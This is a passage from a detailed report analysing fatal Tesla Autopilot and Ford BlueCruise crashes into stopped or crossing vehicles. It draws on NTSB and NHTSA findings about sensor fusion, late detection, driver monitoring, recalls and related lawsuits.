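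Drivable Space may also have little effect on crossing trailers, because the camera can see open road underneath them. The Model 3 at Delray Beach crashed nine months after Tesla released the function. If that car had it, which seems likely for a 2018 model, the function did not prevent the crash.

### The probable cause

The NTSB listed Autopilot first in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, unlike in the Florida crashes. It determined that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of system limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB noted in its findings, but not in the probable cause, that the car gave no warning and did not brake.

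The evidence that the driver was playing a game on his phone is strong but indirect. Logs show that a strategy game was open on the screen when he crashed. In the 11.5 minutes before, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the NTSB's estimate of 200 for online play. The game had also been active during his commute on each of the previous four days. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving.

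The NTSB found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. On this kind of road, the car gave its first visual alert only after three minutes without detecting hands on the wheel. It had given two visual alerts and one audible alert earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes. In the final minute, it detected no hands on the wheel 43 percent of the time.

The NTSB blamed the severity of the Tesla driver's injuries partly on the damaged attenuator and concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if it had been working. A Toyota Prius had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage. The state's transportation department discovered it eight days after the Prius crash but did not replace the attenuator until three days after the Tesla crash. The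 NTSB wrote a separate report on California's late repairs.

### Tesla's position and the lawsuit

Tesla said that the driver was distracted, according to Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024). Soon after the crash, it had also said publicly that the car had given him warnings and that his hands were not on the wheel in the last six seconds. The NTSB's data support both statements, though the warnings came at least 15 minutes before the crash and were unrelated to the barrier. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation in April 2018 because, as Wagman reported, the company had released information before the NTSB vetted it. Tesla continued to answer the investigators' technical questions.

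The driver's family sued Tesla in April 2019. Their lawyer accused the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers," according to Fortune's *Tesla Sued Over Fatal Crash Blamed on Alleged Autopilot Malfunction* (2019). The family also claimed that Tesla had repeatedly exaggerated what its technology could do.

Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Its lawyers said the purpose was to "end years of litigation," LegalReader's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Autopilot-related Crash in California* (2024) reported. Elon Musk had said in 2022 that Tesla would never settle "an unjust case," according to Quartz's *Tesla has settled a lawsuit over an Apple engineer's fatal 2018 crash*. Companies settle for many reasons,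 so the settlement is weak evidence about whether Autopilot was defective. It also avoided a trial, where a jury could have decided that question and Tesla's engineers might have had to explain what the radar detected.

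## Crash reports: parked emergency vehicles and other stopped cars

The cars at Williston, Delray Beach and Mountain View gave no collision warning. The Model S that hit a fire truck in Culver City gave one half a second before the impact, and most of the Teslas that later hit emergency vehicles on highways also gave warnings. A warning means that at least one sensor had detected the obstacle. The open questions in these crashes are why the detection came so late and why the car often did so little in response.

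### Culver City, January 22, 2018

At about 8:40 a.m., a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 because of an earlier crash on the other side of the freeway. A police car was parked behind it on the shoulder, and both had their emergency lights on. The Model S approached in heavy traffic behind a large SUV or pickup truck.

The NTSB reconstructed the last 15 seconds from data that Tesla downloaded from the car. From 7 to 4 seconds before the crash, the Tesla held 21 mph while the gap to the slowing SUV shrank from 148 to 108 feet. Three to four seconds before the crash, the SUV moved right to go around the fire truck. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated the car toward the 80 mph the driver had set. Forward collision warning (FCW) sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, but automatic emergency braking (AEB)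 did not activate, and the car hit the truck at 30.9 mph.

This is a cut-out, which is hard for both sensors. Until the SUV moved, it hid the fire truck from the camera and probably blocked much of the radar signal. TACC was also matching the SUV's speed, which kept the Tesla slow.

Once the SUV left the lane, the camera software had only seconds to recognize a truck standing at an angle, which is harder than recognizing one seen squarely from behind. The radar had never tracked the truck moving, so a filter based on past motion would have discarded its echo. Tesla's 2016 update was supposed to help the radar when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. The Culver City car had much newer software, installed 25 days before the crash, but still accelerated.

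### Was there enough time?

The table estimates how much room the car had, assuming it accelerated steadily from 21 to 30.9 mph over the last 3 seconds. The last two columns are for TACC's braking limit and a hard emergency stop.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to fire truck (m) | Needed to stop at 0.5 g (m) | Needed to stop at 0.9 g (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.0 | 35 | 9 | 5 |
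| 2 | 24.3 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.49 | 29.3 | 7 | 17 | 10 |

TACC could have stopped the car by starting to brake at least 1.2 seconds before impact, or by braking hard as late as about 0.7 seconds before. The software therefore had two to three seconds after the SUV changed lanes to confirm that the truck was there. It missed the last chance for an emergency stop by about a fifth of a second. Full braking at the moment of the warning would still have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

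The low speed made this a fairly easy cut-out. At 65 mph, a car covers 87 meters in 3 seconds and TACC needs 86 meters to stop, so with 3 seconds of warning it would have to brake almost immediately. Tesla's manual warned that TACC might not brake for a stationary vehicle after a cut-out, especially above 50 mph. The Culver City car was traveling at less than half that speed when the SUV moved away.

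### A warning without braking

Tesla's emergency braking might not activate when the driver seemed to be avoiding the crash. That can't explain why it didn't activate in the Culver City crash, because the NTSB found that the driver neither braked nor steered. At 7 meters away, it was also too late for him to steer clear.

The two remaining explanations are that only one sensor had reported the truck, so the agreement rule kept the brakes off, or that both had reported it, but half a second was too short for the software to match the reports and decide to brake. Investigators took the camera and radar unit to Washington for analysis, but the NTSB's brief doesn't separately record what each one detected.

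The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, his use of Autopilot in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that let him disengage from driving. He had a coffee and a bagel, and a witness in the next lane thought he was looking at a phone. In 29 minutes of Autopilot use, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. At speeds between 8 and 25 mph, it waited 10 minutes before reminding him to hold the wheel. Tesla replied that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Fortune, 2019), but even if that is true on average, it doesn't explain why the car accelerated toward a fire truck.

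### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation that August, lists 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The Culver City crash is the earliest. Most of the crashes happened after dark, and the scenes had flashing lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or road cones. All the Teslas had Autopilot or TACC switched on during the approach.

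By June 2022, when NHTSA published an update, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), it had added six crashes and dropped one. The dropped crash, in Laguna Beach, involved a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. The remaining 16 caused 15 injuries and one death. Some of the Teslas had hit road-maintenance trucks rather than emergency vehicles. (The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes and led to a recall in December 2023, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).)

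NHTSA found that forward collision warning (FCW) activated immediately before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and that automatic emergency braking (AEB) then intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which left a driver who had been relying on it almost no time to react. NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged.

In most of the crashes, the car detected something in its path, but only when the crash was already close. This counts against the explanation that the camera and the radar both failed to detect parked emergency vehicles at all.

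Cut-outs probably don't account for most of these late detections. Where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 230 meters in that time, and TACC needs only 86 meters to stop. A sensor may need to be closer than a person to make out a parked truck, but the software would have had about five seconds to spare on an average approach at that speed.

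NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the wheel, which was how Tesla measured whether drivers were paying attention. Nine of the 11 cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on.

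### What late braking says about the two sensors

A car that hits something despite emergency braking did not necessarily detect it late. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) on Culver City, that car's software would release the emergency brakes once they had cut its speed by 25 mph. The limit would hardly have mattered at Culver City, because the car never went much faster than 25 mph. If the Williston car had the same limit, AEB would have slowed it only from 74 mph to 49, even if it had detected the obstacle early enough to stop.

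Late detection better explains the 16 crashes, though, because the warnings also came just before impact. A car that had detected the obstacle early should at least have warned the driver sooner.

It is harder to determine which sensor was late. Under the agreement rule, braking can't begin until the slower sensor has reported the object. Suppose a car is doing 65 mph, the radar reports a parked police car from 150 meters away, and the camera software recognizes it at 30 meters. The car then brakes at 0.9 g for the last 30 meters and hits the police car at about 40 mph. Only the camera is late, but the car would brake at the same moment if the radar also didn't report the police car until 30 meters.

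For cars that followed the agreement rule, the braking still shows that both sensors eventually reported the obstacle. It is unclear how many of the 16 followed it, because NHTSA's summary doesn't sort the crashes by hardware, and from June 2018 Tesla's Drivable Space function could brake using the camera alone. For a car with that function, late braking shows only that at least one sensor had detected something.

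The "about half" figure is also not a detection rate, because the list omits any Tesla that stopped in time for a fire truck or slowed enough for its driver to take over.

### Can flashing lights confuse the camera?

Most of the first 11 crashes happened after dark, so the emergency lights may have disturbed the camera. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on video from several driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3.

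The researchers used the Tesla's camera to record a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, switching on red and blue lights on the Civic halfway through. They ran the video through four widely used object detectors, programs that find objects in an image and give each a confidence score between 0 and 1. With the lights off, the scores for the Civic stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and at least three detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of images, a detector's score for the car dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

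The lights were very likely the cause. In a test with another camera and a set of blue lights, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lights measured the same rhythm. Adding software that tracks objects from one image to the next did not solve the problem.

The effect depended heavily on the lights and the surroundings. One detector scored a car with blue lights at 0.9 or higher in 90 percent of images. With red and blue lights, the score fell below 0.4 in a fifth of images. The team also filmed a car with flashing lights from five meters away as evening fell. The same detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness.

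This suggests that flashing lights would delay recognition more often than prevent it. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts about 0.8 seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels 22 meters in that time. If the software needs several good images in a row before it accepts a vehicle, a dip in the score could restart the count. A few lost cycles would use up most of the five seconds to spare on a typical approach. Such a delay would fit the late warnings NHTSA found, but nobody has shown that it happened in Tesla's software.

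Feldman and colleagues had no access to that software and say that their results may not apply to it. They tested the camera of a 2023 car, while all the crashes on NHTSA's list happened by January 2022. The explanation also fits the Culver City crash poorly, because the effect was weak in daylight, when that crash happened.

Flashing lights don't affect radar, and the researchers note that the radar's failure still needs an explanation. It may not need one under the agreement rule, which requires both the camera and the radar to detect an object before the car brakes. If the camera detected the vehicle too late, the car would not have braked in time even with a working radar.

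Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. When the team reported its findings, NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" when flashing lights were present. Tesla thanked the team but treated the matter as deliberate tampering, which its program for reporting security flaws did not cover. Yet Tesla had already worked on detecting emergency lights in low light, and in October 2021 NHTSA had asked the company about software updates meant to improve it.

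*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring organization AAA, describes a related effect in track tests of complete cars, using a pedestrian dummy in high-visibility clothing. By day the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night the results varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The tests show that clothing meant to make pedestrians more visible to drivers can stop a car from detecting them, though reflective strips are not the same as flashing lights.

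Better training may fix much of this. The team found that a large public collection of driving images had no pictures of emergency lights flashing at night, so the team added artificial ones, retrained the detectors and filtered out the glare. One detector's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.71, but another's rose only from 0.49 to 0.56.

### Key Largo: a car that detected the obstacle

On April 25, 2019, a 2019 Model S ran a stop sign at a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Its driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The Tesla hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the intersection, and the Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

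The evidence in the resulting lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, gave more detail about what the car had detected than the NTSB's reports on the four earlier crashes did. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the two people, according to the case summary in Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car had detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space. The car did not alert the driver, and AEB did not activate.

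If this account is right, the car failed to act on what its sensors had detected, so a third sensor or a better camera would not obviously have helped. A detection in the last second and a half would have come too late to prevent the crash, because an emergency stop from 62 mph takes about 44 meters, but it could still have triggered a warning or some braking. Tesla had released Drivable Space for this kind of situation ten months earlier.

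McGee's use of the accelerator may partly explain why the car did not brake. McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph, then pressed the pedal, which overrode TACC and took the car to 62 mph (CleanTechnica, 2025). On the Culver City car, pressing the accelerator also ended emergency braking. If the newer car worked the same way, pressing the pedal could have prevented it from braking automatically. This is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a warning, because a driver accelerating toward a parked car especially needs one.

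### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla asked the federal court in Miami to decide the case without a trial. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let other claims proceed, Fortune (2025) reported. She ruled that McGee's admittedly unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025).

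In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers," as quoted by Carscoops. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

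The verdict is weak evidence about the sensors because the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. A juror could have held the company partly responsible for that reason alone.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked the court in July 2026 to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other industry groups also filed a brief. They argue that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

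## Fleet data: how common these crashes were, and what happened without radar

Investigators examined the crashes described so far because they were severe or fitted a pattern, so those cases can't show how often Autopilot ran into things. NHTSA came closest to a count in the investigation that began with the crashes at emergency scenes. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes, some in cars that no longer had a radar.

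### What NHTSA counted

An initial allegation that Autopilot was on during or just before a crash was enough to put it on the list. NHTSA studied 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using event data recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. The other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, came from reports that an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to file since 2021. The agency relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives for these crashes and had video and logs for only some.

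| What happened | Detailed review | Later reports | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |

NHTSA set aside about half the crashes. In 165 of them, another vehicle was at fault, and in 131, the agency could not determine what had happened. In 81, Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, and 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance package. Four of the undetermined crashes were fatal, so 13 is the minimum number of fatal frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, also gives the number as "at least 13."

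All the fatal crashes that NHTSA kept were frontal. The category of 211 crashes covers any vehicle, object or person in the car's path, so not all of them were crashes into stopped or crossing vehicles. NHTSA did not publish how many of the obstacles were stationary, how many of the cars braked, or what the camera and radar reported in any of the crashes.

The data don't show a trend in frontal crashes. Their share fell from 32 percent of crashes in the detailed review to 13 percent in the later reports, but their number rose from about 31 a year in the review to 68 in a single year of the later reports. Both changes could come from a growing fleet and from the reporting order, which changed the kinds of crashes that reached NHTSA.

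### How long the hazard was in view

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed review, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. The last column of the table shows how far a car travels in that time at 65 mph, a speed chosen for illustration.

| Time in view | Crashes | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 291 m or more |
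| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 145 to 291 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 58 to 145 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | less than 58 m |

At 65 mph, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) needs 86 meters to stop the car, while a hard emergency stop takes about 48. In 59 of the 109 crashes, a car at that speed would have had at least two seconds to confirm the hazard and could still have stopped with TACC's gentler braking. A cut-out that reveals a stopped car three seconds ahead can't explain those crashes, but it could explain many of the 42 in the next group, where the software would have had between a third of a second and about three seconds to confirm the hazard before it had to brake hard.

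The times are better evidence about drivers than about cameras and radar, because a sensor may need to be closer to a hazard than a person does to make it out.

In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent either did not steer or steered that late. At least 60 percent therefore neither braked nor steered in time. Drivers who braked in time usually had no crash to report, so these figures don't measure how often Autopilot drivers fail to respond to hazards.

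### The driver as the third layer

A Level 2 car hits something in its lane only if both the automation and the driver fail, so the driver is a third layer of protection behind the camera and the radar. Unusually for a layer of protection, the driver's reliability depends on how well the other two have been working.

Suppose 10,000 obstacles appear in front of cars whose automation fails to respond to 1,000 of them. If the drivers have learned to watch closely and miss only one in 100 of those, there are 10 crashes. If better software fails to respond to only 100, but the drivers have grown used to it and miss one in 10 of those, there are still 10 crashes, even though the software fails a tenth as often.

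These numbers are invented, but research gives some reason to expect an effect in this direction. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a report on two crashes of Ford cars, describes several studies. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) gave viewers brief glimpses of driving scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard, and the viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers who had looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

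Neither study tested people supervising automation, so neither shows how large the effect is in a Tesla. Their results do suggest why it might be large. When a car handles nearly everything, hazards that need the driver are rare, and long glances away from the road feel safe.

Cicchino (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. According to the NTSB, the Level 2 systems did not lower the crash rate. That result is consistent with lost attention cancelling the benefit of automation, but also with automated steering having little effect on crashes.

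Autopilot's controls may have made the problem worse. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched off if they persisted. In the competing systems it tested, drivers could steer briefly, and the automation then resumed by itself. A driver who learns that a firm touch on the wheel ends Autosteer has a reason not to help steer. Some drivers also switched Autosteer off without noticing, while TACC kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 such crashes in the detailed review, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer was switched off.

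The drivers in the crashes had also passed Tesla's attention test, which measured force on the steering wheel. NHTSA took this as evidence that the test was too weak.

### The 2023 recall

In January 2017, after the Williston crash, NHTSA found no defect and concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the risk of misuse. It had changed its view by late 2023, when it discussed its new findings with Tesla. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States.

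Tesla's filing said that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. The remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA described the defect as a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority," meaning that the car did much of the driving while doing little to ensure the driver was watching.

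The agency assumed that Autopilot would meet obstacles it could not handle. The defect was in what happened when the driver then did not step in. The recall therefore contains almost no information about the sensors and leaves open whether the camera or the radar was at fault.

NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query the same day to assess whether Tesla's remedy worked. The 956 crashes in the investigation all happened before the recall, so they can't be used to judge the remedy.

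### Why the reports do not give a crash rate

A crash rate needs a full count of crashes and the number of miles driven with the system on. NHTSA had neither for Autopilot.

Tesla learns of most crashes when the car sends data, which requires a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received this data only when an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device had fired. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that American police report. If Autopilot crashes were typical, Tesla would automatically receive data on fewer than one in five. The share missed is probably smaller for frontal crashes at highway speed, where airbags usually deploy, but NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had not reported. Tesla's published crash rates also typically count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired.

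Other manufacturers know even less about their crashes. The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 reports under NHTSA's order from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total for all Level 2 systems. Ford filed 35, and has told NHTSA that about 2.5 million of its vehicles have a Level 2 system. Taken at face value, these figures would mean Tesla had more than 80 times as many crashes per car.

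That comparison is close to worthless because most of Tesla's reports came from its data link, while Ford's data programs were not designed to detect crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on an owners' forum and of another when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

NHTSA looked at how each crash happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it. It said it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts. This evidence is enough to support a finding about drivers, but a claim about how often the camera and radar fail together would need the missing numbers.

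### Tesla removes the radar

On May 25, 2021, Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America would have no radar, starting with that month's deliveries. The Model S and Model X followed in 2022. Tesla called the camera-only system Tesla Vision.

Elon Musk had told investors in April that radar was one of the last "crutches" Tesla wanted to drop on its way to full autonomy, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). In a tweet that month, he asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that he believed vision because it was much more precise.

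Under the agreement rule, the car did not brake when the camera and radar disagreed. Without radar, braking depends on the camera alone. If the camera software stays the same, removing radar can therefore reduce the number of misses but not increase it.

But the radar had also been reducing false braking. Without it, Tesla might have had to make the camera software require more certainty before reporting an obstacle, which would raise the number of misses again. The company also gave up the possibility of braking on radar alone, which it had planned in 2016. If some cars were already braking for obstacles that only the radar had reported, removing it would have made those cars worse at detecting obstacles. In principle, then, removing the radar could have raised or lowered the crash rate.

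The safety-rating organizations reacted at once. NHTSA's website stopped listing forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) for the new cars, Fortune (2021) reported. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after April 27, and the IIHS planned to remove its highest rating. Consumer Reports was concerned that cars without radar might lack the safety features, not that the features had performed badly in a test.

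### Why the change is a poor experiment

Tesla changed other features when it removed radar, so comparing crashes in cars made before and after the change can't isolate the effect of radar. At first, Autosteer in the camera-only cars worked only below 75 mph and kept a longer minimum following distance, according to The Driven. Both limits would reduce crashes into obstacles ahead, whatever the sensors did. Tesla said it would restore the restricted features within weeks, so the camera-only cars also differed from one another.

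NHTSA's reporting order took effect in the summer of 2021, within about three months of the first deliveries without radar. A rise in reported crashes after that date could therefore reflect more complete reporting rather than more crashes.

It is also hard to sort the cars by whether they were using radar. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* gives technicians instructions for disconnecting a car's radar, and its *2021+ Model X Service Manual* describes the radar's heater as non-functional since the introduction of Tesla Vision. A car built with radar may therefore have been driving on cameras alone when it crashed, and its model year would not show this.

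Even good records might not have been enough to show whether radar helped. Suppose the 68 frontal crashes in the later reports were split evenly between cars with and without radar, and both groups had driven the same known number of miles. By the usual statistical standard, one group's crash rate would have to be about 60 percent higher than the other's to make chance an unlikely explanation. A radar that prevented a fifth of these crashes would be well worth having, but its effect would be too small to distinguish from chance.

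NHTSA didn't compare crash rates for Teslas with and without radar. It wrote that crashes with late or no evasive action by the driver occurred "across all Tesla hardware versions and crash circumstances." That statement is about how drivers responded, so it doesn't show whether the cars without radar crashed more or less often than the others.

### Warrenton and other crashes without radar

In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic near Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The crash was fatal. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

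Tesla had stopped fitting radar to the Model Y two years earlier, so the car at Warrenton almost certainly had none. The crash otherwise closely resembles those at Williston and Delray Beach. Tesla said that at Delray Beach no object from the vision system ever matched the radar data, so the car might have stopped if it had been allowed to act on the camera alone. The Warrenton car had no radar data to match, and it still hit the trailer. This kind of crash can therefore happen without a rule requiring two sensors to agree.

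It may still have been the deciding factor in the earlier crashes, because the camera software had changed a lot by 2023. NHTSA did not report whether the Warrenton car braked or warned its driver, so the camera may have missed the truck or recognized it too late. The crash also does not show that a radar would have helped, because Tesla's older radars may well have discarded the echo from a crossing trailer.

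NHTSA described one other recent crash, in which a 2022 Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. Tesla built that car, too, after dropping radar from the model. The agency said that both the bus and the child would have been visible to an attentive driver. A pedestrian is a much smaller target than a trailer, so the two crashes have little in common beyond the missing radar and the driver's failure to react.

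### Ford's BlueCruise and stationary cars

Ford kept radar in its BlueCruise system. Like Autopilot, BlueCruise is Level 2, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera tracks their eyes. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stopped cars at night, killing three people.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Ford BlueCruise on April 25, 2024, the day it closed its Autopilot investigation, and upgraded the Ford investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) reports that Ford's adaptive cruise control uses both the camera and the radar, but that Ford designed it not to respond to any stationary object when the car is traveling at 62 mph or more. Ford did this because of the risk of false detections at long distances.

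The NTSB gives the limit as 65 mph (about 105 km/h) and defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. So Ford combined two filters that other manufacturers used, one based on speed and one based on whether the object had moved. Ford's speed limit, which the owner's manual did not mention, was far higher than Volvo's 30 km/h.

Both Mach-Es were traveling at more than 70 mph, above the speed limit Ford set for cruise control to brake for stopped cars. They would not have slowed down even if the camera and radar had both detected the stopped car perfectly. A third sensor would have changed that only if it made false detections so rare that Ford could remove the limit.

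That left AEB, which had no such speed limit for vehicles but required high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. In its manual, Ford said that emergency braking worked up to the car's top speed but warned that it might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night.

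NHTSA found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two involving Mach-Es and two involving other Fords. It also collected 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Many drivers complained that the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle and that they or the emergency braking system had to brake hard. So in at least some of these cases, the emergency system detected a vehicle that the cruise control had not slowed for.

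### San Antonio: a clear view and no record

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 meters, or 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. The driver of a car ahead had swerved around it at least five seconds earlier by her estimate, and the NTSB concluded that this was not a cut-out.

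This would have been a good test of what each sensor could detect, but the BlueCruise module, which should have stored that information, recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but the NTSB noted that the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash and could not determine why the module had failed. Other recorders showed that AEB was switched on and never commanded braking.

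The NTSB attributed the crash to the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation. It also listed the sensing failure as a contributing factor in the probable cause, which it had not done in its reports on the two Florida crashes. It wrote that the system had been unable "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead."

### Philadelphia: what the sensors recorded

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra, which was behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. This time the module worked. It recorded data five times a second for the two seconds before impact, including the vehicle identified ahead from the combined camera and radar data.

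| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra (m) | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64 | moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and to the right |
| 1.8 | 57 | moving vehicle, 71 m ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 | none |
| 0.4 | 13 | stationary vehicle, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | 6 | stationary vehicle, 8 m ahead |

The NTSB identified the moving vehicle as probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For the next second or so, the system recorded no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was in the lane and less than 51 meters away. It then detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before the crash. Full braking at that point would have reduced the speed by only about 8 mph. The car did not brake. Braking required a confidence rating of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the rating was 0 throughout. The system requested a warning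 in the last fifth of a second.

A separate entry in the data shows that the camera channel never detected a threat. The NTSB therefore thought the late detection most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. Yet a camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 meters ahead. As at Delray Beach, the camera recorded the obstacle, but the software did not treat it as one.

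This is stronger evidence of joint failure than any of the Tesla crashes. The camera channel never reported the Elantra as a threat, and the radar channel probably reported it too late to matter. The module stored only the combined result, so the radar may have received a good echo much earlier and discarded it because the Elantra was not moving.

It is less clear whether the two failures had a common cause. A stopped car at night is dark, which hampers the camera, and motionless, which hampers the radar, so the sensors could fail at the same time for different reasons. The Genesis might have been a common cause if it hid the Elantra from both sensors until the Genesis swerved. The NTSB couldn't tell, because the recording began after the Genesis had moved out of the way. When the recording began, the Ford was 64 meters from the Elantra and needed about 57 meters to stop, so if the Elantra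 had only just come into view, the system had about a fifth of a second to prevent the crash.

### Two drivers the car considered attentive

Ford's driver monitoring was more direct than Tesla's steering-wheel check, but it failed in both crashes. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. In San Antonio, the system classed the driver as attentive even though he spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. In Philadelphia, it rated the driver as attentive with high confidence, though she had probably been drinking heavily and appeared to be holding a phone just above the steering wheel, in line with the road.

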